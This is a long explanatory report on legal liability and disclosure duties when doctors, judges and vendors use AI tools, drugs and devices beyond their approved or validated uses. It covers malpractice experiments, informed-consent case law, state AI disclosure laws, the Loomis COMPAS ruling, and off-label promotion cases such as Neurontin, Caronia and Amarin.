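In the American results, doctors who gave the same treatment scored about 0.4 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it, while those who gave a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. All the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find the doctor's decision reasonable even when it went against both the AI and standard care.

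Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that both the AI's advice and standard care influenced all three groups. The evidence is weak for the German physicians, whose ratings depended on whether the doctor had followed the AI but not detectably on whether the AI had recommended standard care. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same case with 2,000 American adults.

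*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined whether radiologists who disagree with AI can reduce their legal risk. In the case described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an AI system correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. According to the study's abstract, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result.

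AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares these figures with 56 percent when no AI was involved. Participants probably took reading the scan first as a sign of independent judgment. The article suggests instead that they were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but that can't be right, because the radiologist rejected the finding in both versions.

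*Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes the earlier experiment that produced the 56 percent figure, which some of the same researchers ran with more than 1,300 participants. In the brain scan case, nearly three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed. Half did so when the AI had missed it too, and only a third when they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Published error rates may therefore help doctors in court as well as warn them beforehand.

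These percentages do not predict real verdicts. Peters cites studies in which patients won fewer than 30 percent of malpractice trials, and real jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the case together. The differences between versions of the same case are more informative. They suggest that jurors hold it against a doctor who rejected AI advice that turned out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the same concern in November. But the doctor experiments did not test the effect of a vendor's warning against the use. Such a warning could make jurors more forgiving of a doctor who rejected the AI's advice and harsher on one who followed it.

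### No court has settled the question

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a professional was negligent for using AI beyond its stated limits. Mello and Neel Guha reviewed more than 800 injury cases about software for a January 2024 article. Few involved AI, so they relied mostly on cases about ordinary software. The *Research Handbook* chapter, published in July 2024, found no case directly addressing how AI changes a doctor's standard of care. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real cases as a reason for running experiments.

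The closest court decisions address other questions. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, for example, a surgeon used a da Vinci robot on a patient whom the manual warned against treating, but the question before the court was the maker's duty to warn the hospital. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, but mostly for misleading the court rather than for negligence towards a client.

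Patients may have been harmed despite the lack of court decisions, because most malpractice claims settle privately and those that reach trial can take years. Some doctors already want legal protection from AI mistakes, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

### A 15-year-old and a stroke tool for adults

An invented case shows how the two rules on labels might apply to AI. A 15-year-old girl arrives at an emergency department with weakness on one side of her body. The hospital's stroke-detection tool, which the FDA has cleared for adults, analyses her brain scan and misses a clot in a large artery. The emergency doctor is reassured by the lack of an alert. Two hours later a radiologist reads the scan and finds the clot, but the girl is permanently disabled. The hospital had no data on how well the tool works in children.

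The doctor's use of the tool was off-label but lawful. Under the minority rule, the girl's lawyers could rely on the label to show that the doctor had departed from the standard of care, and the doctor would have to justify using an adult tool on a child. Their case would be stronger if the label specifically warned against using the tool on children. If the label listed only adults, the doctor could argue that leaving children out is not a warning, and a court might agree.

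Under the majority rule, the girl would also need an expert to testify that a competent doctor would have acted differently. The expert could criticise the doctor for running the tool on a 15-year-old or for trusting the result. Running the tool did little harm by itself, since it only moves suspicious scans up the queue. Trusting the result is harder to defend, because the FDA had warned in 2022 that the absence of an alert does not rule out a blockage, even in adults, the patients such tools are meant for.

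The missing test data would matter because the doctor has a duty to be well informed, though its absence doesn't prove that the tool works badly in teenagers. The doctor's expert might cite the South Korean study in which adult chest X-ray software did well on older children, and add that a 15-year-old's arteries are much like an adult's. But that study tested a different product on a different part of the body. Strokes in children are rare, so one hospital might never collect enough scans for a proper test. The hospital could still ask the maker for data and, if there were none, have a radiologist read every child's scan immediately. An expert could fairly call that the competent course, because it takes little effort and avoids relying on an untested result.

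The girl would also have to prove causation under either rule. If the tool would have missed the same clot in an adult, using it off-label on a child did not cause her injury. The two-hour delay might still have caused it, if the doctor would otherwise have called a radiologist immediately and earlier treatment would probably have prevented the disability. Her best argument is therefore that the doctor trusted the tool too much, and the label is evidence for that.

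In a state that followed the restatement, the doctor could not win just by showing that most hospitals use the tool on teenagers. The girl's expert could answer that doctors who know the evidence do not consider that use competent. But the jury could consider the hospital's resources. If the hospital had no radiologist on duty at night, an untested alert might have been better than none, provided nobody treated the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong.

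Now suppose the hospital had switched the tool off for everyone under 18, the girl's scan had waited two hours in the ordinary queue, and an expert later showed that the tool would have flagged it. She could argue that the hospital was negligent to stay within the label, but she would probably lose, because nobody had shown that the tool worked in patients her age. She would have a much better chance if a good study in teenagers had already appeared and other stroke centres had begun using the tool on them.

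## Must the patient or client be told?

American courts generally require doctors to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and the alternatives, but not to say that the treatment is off-label. New state laws on AI, by contrast, require doctors to say that they are using AI, but not that it hasn't been tested on patients like the one they are treating.

### Two tests of what a doctor must disclose

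American courts use one of two tests, depending on the state, to decide whether a doctor told a patient enough for informed consent. Under the physician-based test, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. Under the patient-based test, they must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding whether to accept the treatment.

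The physician-based test offers little to a patient who didn't know that a drug was off-label. Mithani (2012), in *Informed Consent for Off-Label Use of Prescription Medications*, writes that nearly all physicians prescribe off-label without telling patients that the drug is not approved for that purpose, so an expert could truthfully testify that silence was normal. The patient has a better argument under the patient-based test, because what doctors usually say does not decide the matter. Pennsylvania uses the patient-based test, but its highest court still ruled against a patient.

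### The bone screw patient who was not told

Branes Southard hurt his back at work in 1987 and again two years later. In October 1992, two surgeons at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia fused part of his spine, using bone screws similar to those in the Buckman case. For that part of the spine, the FDA put the screws in Class III, its most strictly regulated category, because it lacked the information to be reasonably sure they were safe and effective. Southard had the screws taken out in May 1994. He and his wife then sued, arguing among other things that the surgeons should have told him about the screws' FDA status.

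The trial court dismissed the claim about FDA status, and a jury rejected the negligence claims. On appeal, the Pennsylvania Superior Court revived the dismissed claim. It reasoned that a well-informed patient might have preferred a more conventional, FDA-approved treatment, so a jury should decide whether the information mattered. The same court applied this ruling to another patient with spinal screws in *Cosom v. Marcotte* (2000).

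In *Southard v. Temple University Hospital* (2001), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed the ruling. Surgeons must disclose the facts, risks, complications and alternatives that a reasonable patient would consider significant. The court held that the FDA's category is none of these, because a patient can't learn from it how serious the operation is, which organs it involves or how it may turn out. Southard's lawyers argued that Class III meant the screws' consequences were unknown, which was itself a risk. The court answered that the FDA's lack of information was "not a qualitative determination that the device is risky or unsafe". In 1998 the FDA had already moved some of these screw systems to a less strictly regulated class for certain uses.

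Southard could still pursue a separate claim that his surgeons had not warned him that the screws might have to be removed. The Supreme Court had not agreed to review that claim and sent it back for trial. A second operation is a physical risk to the patient, the kind the law expects a surgeon to discuss.

By mid-1992, according to the FDA itself, surgeons regarded these screws as the standard of care for the spine. The FDA lacked the evidence it wanted, but surgeons had a good deal of experience with the screws. The ruling therefore does not clearly settle whether a doctor must tell a patient that nobody has studied a treatment at all, and that limit matters for AI. Pennsylvania later passed a law requiring a patient's consent before a doctor uses an approved drug or device "in an experimental manner". The court did not apply it because it was passed after Southard's surgery. The law might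 cover an untested off-label use, depending on what a court considers experimental.

### Decisions on both sides

Most courts that have considered the question agree with Pennsylvania's. Bexis lists ten other decisions from 1996 to 2006, including state rulings from Texas, Nevada, Louisiana, New Jersey, Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. In 2009 Maryland's highest court reached a similar result when it excluded an expert who would have testified only that a stent was not approved for the patient's condition.

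Bexis is not a neutral source on these cases. He is James Beck, who wrote the 1998 article with Elizabeth Azari, and by his own account he worked on seven of the eleven cases in his main list, including Southard's. The rulings are real, and the Pennsylvania court cited three of them with approval. But he published the list in 2011, and he wrote it to argue that the question was settled.

Some judges have disagreed. In 1994 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that a jury could find the screws' FDA status material, after an expert testified that nobody had proved them safe and effective. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that decision unpersuasive. In 2009 a federal court in South Dakota allowed a similar claim because it expected the state's own courts to do so, although the patient then lost at trial. A New York trial court had also treated FDA status as relevant in 1992, but that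 case involved an injectable drug that the FDA had not approved. According to Bexis, no appellate decision supported such claims as of 2011. The two Pennsylvania Superior Court rulings had supported them until the state's Supreme Court reversed the first.

### Would patients want to know?

Rosoff and Coleman argue that the courts have got this wrong. They find it hard to imagine a more material fact than the lack of established safety and efficacy for a treatment. They cite a 2004 poll in which 51 percent of Americans believed, wrongly, that doctors may prescribe a drug only for the diseases it is approved for, and only 31 percent disagreed. A patient with this mistaken belief will take a doctor's silence as a sign that the FDA has reviewed the use.

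They also object that consent rules depend on who is prescribing. If a researcher gives patients a drug for an untested purpose in a trial, federal law treats it as research, and the patients must consent to taking part in an experiment. If a doctor prescribes the same drug for the same purpose, it counts as ordinary treatment. The patient faces the same uncertainty either way, and in ordinary treatment there may be nobody recording the results.

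Those on the other side reply that a use is not risky just because the label omits it. Approval does not guarantee safety either. Mithani gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that seriously harmed patients who took it for approved uses. A doctor who stresses that one drug is off-label may therefore make the patient too confident in another that is on-label. A seriously ill patient might also refuse a useful drug if told that the FDA had not approved it for her disease.

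Bexis adds that if the FDA approves a use tomorrow based on studies doctors can read today, the medical facts will be the same on both days, so the conversation with the patient should be too. For example, a cardiologist had no medical reason to tell a 14-year-old's parents something different about mavacamten on 1 October 2026 than on 29 September.

This is a good argument against requiring doctors to recite a drug's regulatory status, but it doesn't justify failing to tell patients when the evidence is weak. Bexis himself writes that patients should be told how well the evidence supports each treatment, and that they can already sue if they aren't. Rosoff and Coleman note that Beck and Azari also accept in their article that facts about risk and efficacy are often material. The remaining dispute is whether FDA status is a good enough proxy for those facts.

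Off-label use often isn't experimental. Rosoff and Coleman describe spinal bone screws as an experimental off-label use, but Bexis notes that the FDA approved that use in 1998, thirteen years before their article appeared. In the Quebec study, off-label drugs caused a clear excess of adverse events only when they lacked strong evidence. A patient therefore learns more from "nobody has tested this drug for your condition" than from "this use is off-label".

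### What British doctors must say

British doctors have a more explicit duty to discuss these matters. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test that also requires doctors to consider what the particular patient would find significant. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, gives separate guidance on prescribing outside a medicine's licence.

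Under that guidance, how much a doctor should say depends on how unusual the prescription is. If prescribing outside the licence is routine and authoritative guidance supports it, as with many children's medicines, a general explanation may be enough. If it is not routine, or a suitable licensed alternative exists, the doctor should tell the patient so and give reasons. Doctors must always answer questions about medicines honestly. This avoids both extremes in the American debate, because doctors don't have to alarm the parents of every child on an ordinary medicine but must still tell patients about a real experiment.

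### Consent when the doctor uses AI

In 2020 the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that existing law imposes no general duty on American doctors to tell patients that they have used AI. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley 2023) sets out his reasoning and disputes parts of it. The physician-based test gives no clear answer, because doctors have not yet developed customs about mentioning AI. Under the patient-based test, courts ask about the diagnosis, the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, but not about how the doctor reached a recommendation. Doctors need not list the journal articles, past patients and half-remembered lectures that influenced them, and Cohen regards an AI system's output as another such influence.

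Cohen drew possible exceptions from earlier cases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a surgeon should have told a patient how little experience he had with an operation that left the patient quadriplegic. By analogy, a general practitioner who uses AI to do a specialist's job might have to tell the patient. Hatherley adds that the same might apply to doctors who are new to an AI system or have a financial stake in its maker. The argument from inexperience would probably fail in Pennsylvania, where the courts treat a doctor's experience as irrelevant to informed consent. Cohen also says that a doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked could breach informed consent, even where there is no duty to volunteer the information.

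Use beyond stated limits is harder to dismiss as another influence on the doctor's thinking. Some legal scholars have compared it to off-label prescribing. A hospital that uses an AI system on patients unlike those in its training data is much like a doctor who prescribes a drug to people the trials left out. Labels can also leave out important gaps in the evidence. Drug labels rarely state that most trial participants shared the same ancestry, so giving the drug to other people is formally on-label even though evidence about them may be missing. Similarly, a small rural clinic may stay within the stated limits of an AI system developed at a leading teaching hospital, even though the system performs badly there.

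Several ethicists conclude from such problems that doctors must disclose their use of AI. They argue that AI systems often lose accuracy in new settings, that doctors may not notice, and that patients are entitled to decide whether to take the risk. Jessica Findley and colleagues base their case for disclosure on patients' likely reactions. People often trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm does better, so many patients might refuse a treatment on learning that AI had helped to choose it. Information that changes many patients' decisions is probably material. Hatherley objects that researchers have observed this distrust when advice comes from an algorithm, not when it comes from a doctor who consulted one.

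Hatherley has changed his position. In his 2023 thesis, he argued that doctors have an ethical duty to disclose their use of AI systems that recommend treatments. One of his examples was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to prolong life, although some patients care more about their quality of life. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejected a duty to disclose the use of AI for decision support. He now argues that if a system is too unreliable for a patient, the doctor should not use it, or should give it only a very narrow role. Asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer, and a hospital might later use the disclosure to excuse an improper use.

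This is a serious objection to disclosure as a substitute for testing. It is weaker when there is no tested alternative, and the lack of tested alternatives is also why so much off-label prescribing involves children. In the invented case of the 15-year-old with a stroke, the hospital's first duty was to have a radiologist read the scan immediately. But if no radiologist was available and the doctors had to rely on software tested only on adults, they should have told her parents, who might have asked about a transfer to another hospital. Telling them would not have excused careless use of the software.

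### What the new state laws require

State legislatures are acting before the courts resolve this question. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Walker, reports that fourteen states passed laws on health AI in 2025.

| Law | What patients must be told |
|---|---|
| California AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | That generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human |
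| Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | That the practitioner uses AI for diagnosis |
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | That the provider uses AI in diagnosis or treatment, at or before the interaction |

A large exception in California's law lets a clinic omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Another California law, AB 489, bars AI tools from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Maine and other states require disclosure or consent for some uses, particularly in mental health and for tools that listen to consultations. Colorado has replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one based on disclosure, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A presidential order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order alone does not cancel them.

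As Chambers describes them, these duties depend on whether a provider uses AI, not on whether anyone has tested it for that use. In Texas, the parents of the 15-year-old would receive the same notice as a 60-year-old the stroke software was designed for. Since most American doctors now use AI for something, patients may soon see such notices everywhere and stop reading them. The laws still have some value because a patient who knows that AI is involved can ask what it was tested on, though few will know to ask.

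Consent can also exist on paper when the patient knows little about it. Patients have brought proposed class actions against major California health systems, alleging that AI note-taking tools recorded their consultations without the consent that state law requires. According to Chambers, the usual problem is that consent procedures look adequate on paper but fail in the consulting room.

Doctors have a practical reason to tell patients more than the statutes require. Chambers lists informed consent as a possible defence to a claim over AI, but only where the provider properly disclosed the system's limitations and risks as well as its use. Telling patients only that AI is being used would probably give the doctor very little protection.

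### What lawyers must tell clients

The American Bar Association addressed the same question for lawyers in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, but it does not bind state courts or bars. It requires lawyers to tell a client who asks whether they used generative AI, and to consult the client if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, for example if they use it to predict the outcome of a lawsuit. It doesn't require them to mention every use.

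A lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, because the tool might later reveal it to others. The lawyer has to explain the particular risk, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

This goes further than the state health laws in one respect, since the lawyer must explain a specific danger and not just disclose that AI is involved. But the duty depends on confidentiality and the importance of the decision. A lawyer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to value a settlement would have to discuss it with the client because settlement is a major decision. That would be true whether or not the vendor had tested the chatbot on such a task, so the client might never learn that it was untested.

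### A risk score that was not designed for sentencing

A Wisconsin criminal case shows what a more specific warning looks like. Prosecutors in La Crosse accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to commit further crimes.

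The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It scores each person from one to ten on three kinds of risk, using criminal records and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three. The report on Loomis included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send an offender to prison.

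The prosecutor told the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. At a later hearing, a defence expert testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge could not know which population it had compared Loomis with. The judge replied that he would have given the same sentence without the scores.

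Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process for three reasons: he could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, they described groups rather than him, and they took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, that a judge who also weighed other evidence was still sentencing an individual, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

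The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits for the judge, along with five cautions:

1. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how COMPAS weighs each factor.
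2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
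5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for use by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

Unlike the Texas and California notices, the fourth and fifth cautions disclose that the tool is being used for an unintended purpose and on a population for which nobody has validated it. The court also said the warning should change as new evidence appeared. But the warning is addressed to the judge. Although Loomis could see the same report and dispute the scores, he could not refuse their use, as a patient could refuse a treatment.

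Such warnings may not achieve much. The report on Loomis already contained the most important one, yet both the prosecutor and the judge relied on the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin treated the warning as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits, and concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". That conclusion is generous, because the judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation.

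Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in an experiment published in 2021. They showed members of the American public details of real past defendants and a computer's prediction, then asked whether they would grant bail. The warnings changed people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Sentencing judges might respond differently, since they have more experience and must explain their reasons. Still, the result suggests that people can understand and believe a warning without acting on it.

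The company that sells COMPAS, now called equivant, emphasised a different part of the ruling. In the headline of its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it says the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though the page also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions.

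## What may a vendor say about uses it has not validated?

A doctor may prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but federal prosecutors can charge its maker with a crime for promoting that use. Since 2012, courts have protected some truthful claims about such uses, and the FDA has relaxed parts of its policy. The same rules cover AI software that is legally a medical device. Other AI vendors are subject mainly to general laws against deceptive advertising.

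### How a sales claim makes a drug illegal

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not expressly forbid off-label promotion. The government reaches that result in steps, which Chin (2012), in *United States v. Caronia*, sets out for a federal appeals court:

1. The Act makes it a crime to ship a misbranded drug across state lines.
2. A drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks "adequate directions for use". FDA regulations define these as directions that let a layperson use the drug safely for its intended purposes.
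3. The intended purposes depend on the maker's objective intent, which prosecutors can prove from advertisements or from what sales staff tell doctors.
4. A claim for a new use is therefore evidence of a new intended use. The label has no directions for that use, so the drug is now misbranded, although neither the drug nor the label has changed.

The maker can't simply write the missing directions, because the FDA must first approve the new use.

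Judge Debra Livingston, who dissented in *Caronia*, gave an older example of how much depends on what the seller says. A hardware store may sell turpentine, but it may not label the bottles "Hamlin's Wizard Oil" and promise that the liquid will heal every sore.

### Where the large penalties come from

The Act's own penalties are small for a large company. *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA* (Engelmayer, 2015) lists them as up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine per occurrence, or three years and $10,000 for repeat offenders and those who meant to defraud. General federal sentencing law allows much larger fines, up to twice the loss a crime causes.

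The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, adds civil damages. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer Americans, do not cover every off-label use. If a maker's promotion leads doctors to prescribe a drug for a use these programmes don't cover, the government can argue that the maker caused each false claim for payment. In 2015 the penalty was $5,000 to $10,000 per claim, plus damages of up to three times the government's loss. At that rate, the penalties for 10,000 prescriptions could total $50 million to $100 million before any damages.

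Engelmayer lists several companies that pleaded guilty. GlaxoSmithKline paid $1 billion in criminal fines and forfeiture in 2012, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18. Abbott paid a $500 million fine the same year over Depakote, an epilepsy drug it had promoted for schizophrenia. Including civil claims, GlaxoSmithKline's settlement came to $3 billion and Abbott's to $1.5 billion.

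### Neurontin

Gabapentin, the drug with the highest off-label share in the 2001 American survey, owed some of its early sales to illegal promotion. Warner-Lambert sold it as Neurontin, which the FDA approved in December 1993 only as an add-on treatment for epilepsy patients already taking another drug. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), the company promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and other conditions. It did so for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better. It also promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected.

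Warner-Lambert paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", where they did little consulting and heard presentations on off-label uses. Some of these events included trips to Hawaii, Florida and the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. The company paid other doctors to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and offer advice on treatment. When one speaker at a company-sponsored event planned to make unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits.

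Warner-Lambert decided not to seek approval for the new uses of Neurontin because the drug's patent was about to expire, and approval would have helped cheap generic copies compete with a successor drug it was developing. Comanor and Needleman argue that makers avoid trials partly because the trials might fail, but Warner-Lambert was worried about what would happen if it won approval.

Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose about 150-fold, from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. The Department of Justice accepted that illegal marketing caused only part of the growth in off-label sales. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then owned by Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty to misbranding the drug and to shipping an unapproved new drug.

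| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $240 million |
| Federal share of Medicaid losses | $83.6 million |
| States' share of Medicaid losses | $68.4 million |
| Harm to consumers, and a programme to correct the marketing | $38 million |

The plea agreement put the loss from the crime at $150 million, which would have allowed a fine of up to $300 million. David Franklin, a former employee who had sued on the government's behalf, received about $24.6 million. The government did not bar Pfizer from its health programmes, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million*. Pfizer later agreed to pay another $325 million to insurers and others who had bought the drug, as Law360's *Pfizer To Pay $325M To End Neurontin Off-Label Suit* reports.

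Neurontin was an easy case because Warner-Lambert made false claims and paid kickbacks. The law is less settled when a company tells doctors the truth about an off-label use.

### The sales representative who won his appeal

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain patients with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. Its active ingredient, GHB, is notorious for its use in sexual assaults. In October 2005 Caronia told a doctor that Xyrem could also treat fibromyalgia and chronic pain, and suggested diagnosis codes to give the insurer. The doctor was working with investigators and recorded the conversation. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to ship a misbranded drug, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 charge.

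The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont voted two to one in December 2012 to overturn Caronia's conviction. The government argued that it had used his sales pitch only as evidence of the drug's intended use. Judge Chin, writing for the majority, replied that prosecutors had highlighted the promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments and treated it as the crime itself. The trial judge had also told the jury that such promotion was not allowed.

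Chin then asked whether the First Amendment allows the government to punish promotion alone. Under a 1980 Supreme Court test, the government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful activity only if it has a substantial interest and the restriction directly serves that interest and goes no further than necessary. Chin accepted that drug safety is a substantial interest. But he reasoned that silencing the maker does little for safety, because doctors may prescribe off-label anyway and anyone except the maker may recommend off-label uses to them. Silencing the maker may also keep useful information from doctors. The government also had less restrictive options, such as warnings, caps on off-label prescriptions, or a ban on an especially worrying use.

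Livingston answered that courts have always used a seller's words to establish what a product is for, and that the ruling cast doubt on the whole basis of American drug law. Her concern is reasonable, because if the government could never use a seller's claims, it would struggle to tell whether a bottle of turpentine was being sold as medicine.

But the majority left that question open. It assumed that promotion may serve as evidence of intended use, and it limited its ruling to approved drugs with lawful off-label uses. False or misleading promotion remains a crime. The government never argued that Caronia had misled anyone, though it might have done so, because he called Xyrem "a very safe drug" when its label carried the FDA's most serious type of warning. Some outside the drug industry also welcomed the result. In the ACLU's *Selling Drugs and First Amendment*, a writer for the group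 called the decision "probably right".

### A judge edits a drug maker's claims

In *Amarin*, a drug company sought legal protection before promoting an unapproved use. Amarin made Vascepa, an omega-3 drug approved for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It wanted to tell doctors about using the drug in patients who had moderately high levels and were already taking statins. Its ANCHOR trial had shown that Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients. The FDA refused to extend the label because lowering triglycerides had not been shown to prevent heart attacks in this group, and it warned Amarin that marketing the drug for this use could count as misbranding.

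One of the disputed statements was that "supportive but not conclusive" research suggested omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The FDA already let makers of chemically similar dietary supplements print this on packages for consumers, but it objected to Amarin telling doctors the same thing.

The FDA argued that *Caronia* depended on the particular facts of that trial. Its lawyer compared off-label promotion to blackmail and jury tampering, crimes that a person can commit by speech alone. Engelmayer disagreed and ruled in August 2015 that the FDA may not bring a misbranding case based only on truthful, non-misleading promotion.

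He then went through Amarin's proposed statements almost line by line. Amarin could describe the ANCHOR results if it also told doctors that the FDA had not approved the use, and why. He changed "benefit" to "benefit, if any" where Amarin had written that the drug's benefit was uncertain. He refused to approve a sentence about favourable treatment guidelines, partly because it sounded like advocacy. Amarin also had to mention three trials in which other drugs had lowered triglycerides without showing any extra benefit for the heart. He warned that a fair statement could become misleading as new studies appeared, and made Amarin responsible for keeping its claims accurate.

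The ruling was preliminary, and no higher court reviewed it. In March 2016 the government agreed to be bound by it for Vascepa, according to Jones Day's *Amarin and FDA Agree to Landmark Settlement on Off-Label Promotion* (2016). Under the *Proposed Stipulation Order* (2016), Amarin could also submit up to two communications a year to the FDA for advance review. A larger trial later found that patients on Vascepa had fewer heart attacks and strokes, and in 2019 the FDA approved the drug to reduce the risk of both.

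Engelmayer did not decide whether truthful promotion could still lead to liability under the False Claims Act, because he found the threat of such liability too speculative. A drug maker whose claims are accurate may therefore avoid a misbranding charge but still face a dispute over who should have paid for the drug.

### What a drug maker may now tell doctors

Chin wondered whether a maker would break the law by filling an order from a doctor who mentioned an off-label use. At the time, the FDA's regulation required a maker that knew of an unapproved use to provide labelling for it. The FDA removed that requirement in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). Under the new text, the FDA will not infer a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" of off-label use, as Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) explains.

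Makers gained less from this than it might seem. According to Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), the FDA can still establish intended use without a promotional claim, using "any relevant source of evidence", including a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on sending doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. It covers journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information*, 2025). If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*). The company doesn't have to submit the material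 to the FDA when first sharing it. The final version adds detail on the scientific standards for sources and on keeping approved and unapproved uses separate (Goodwin, *How to (Finally) Get Your SIUU Out*, 2025).

When the FDA issued the guidance, it described it as "not for current implementation" and took comments until 21 February 2025 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*, 2025). Such guidance describes how the agency plans to enforce the law and does not bind courts.

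The table combines the 2025 guidance with the two court rulings and with draft FDA guidance from 2011 on answering questions.

| Situation | What the maker may do |
|---|---|
| A doctor asks privately about an unapproved use | Have medical staff answer that question, truthfully and with balance, and keep a record. Sales staff should have no say in the content. |
| Someone asks in public, such as on an internet forum | Explain that the use is unapproved and give contact details, but no information about the use |
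| The maker wants to send doctors a study or guideline | Send it, if the source meets the FDA's scientific standards and the maker keeps it separate from promotion of approved uses |
| The maker wants to promote the use in its own words | Risk it only with truthful, non-misleading claims. *Caronia* binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. |

### AI devices and their advertisements

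The 2021 rule also covers medical devices. Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, evidence of a device's intended use includes "advertising matter" and oral or written statements. If the maker of a cleared stroke-alert tool told hospitals that the tool could diagnose strokes, the maker would be promoting a new use, as Caronia did.

Nobody has measured how often makers of AI devices promote uses they have not validated. The closest study, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), compared the marketing of 119 devices with their public FDA clearance summaries. All had significant software and were cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. The marketing matched the summary for 96 devices (81 percent). For 15 (13 percent), the company advertised AI or used terms such as "machine learning", but the summary did not mention AI and the FDA did not list the device as AI-enabled. Ten of these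 15 were in radiology. The other eight devices (7 percent) were borderline cases, marketed with words like "smart".

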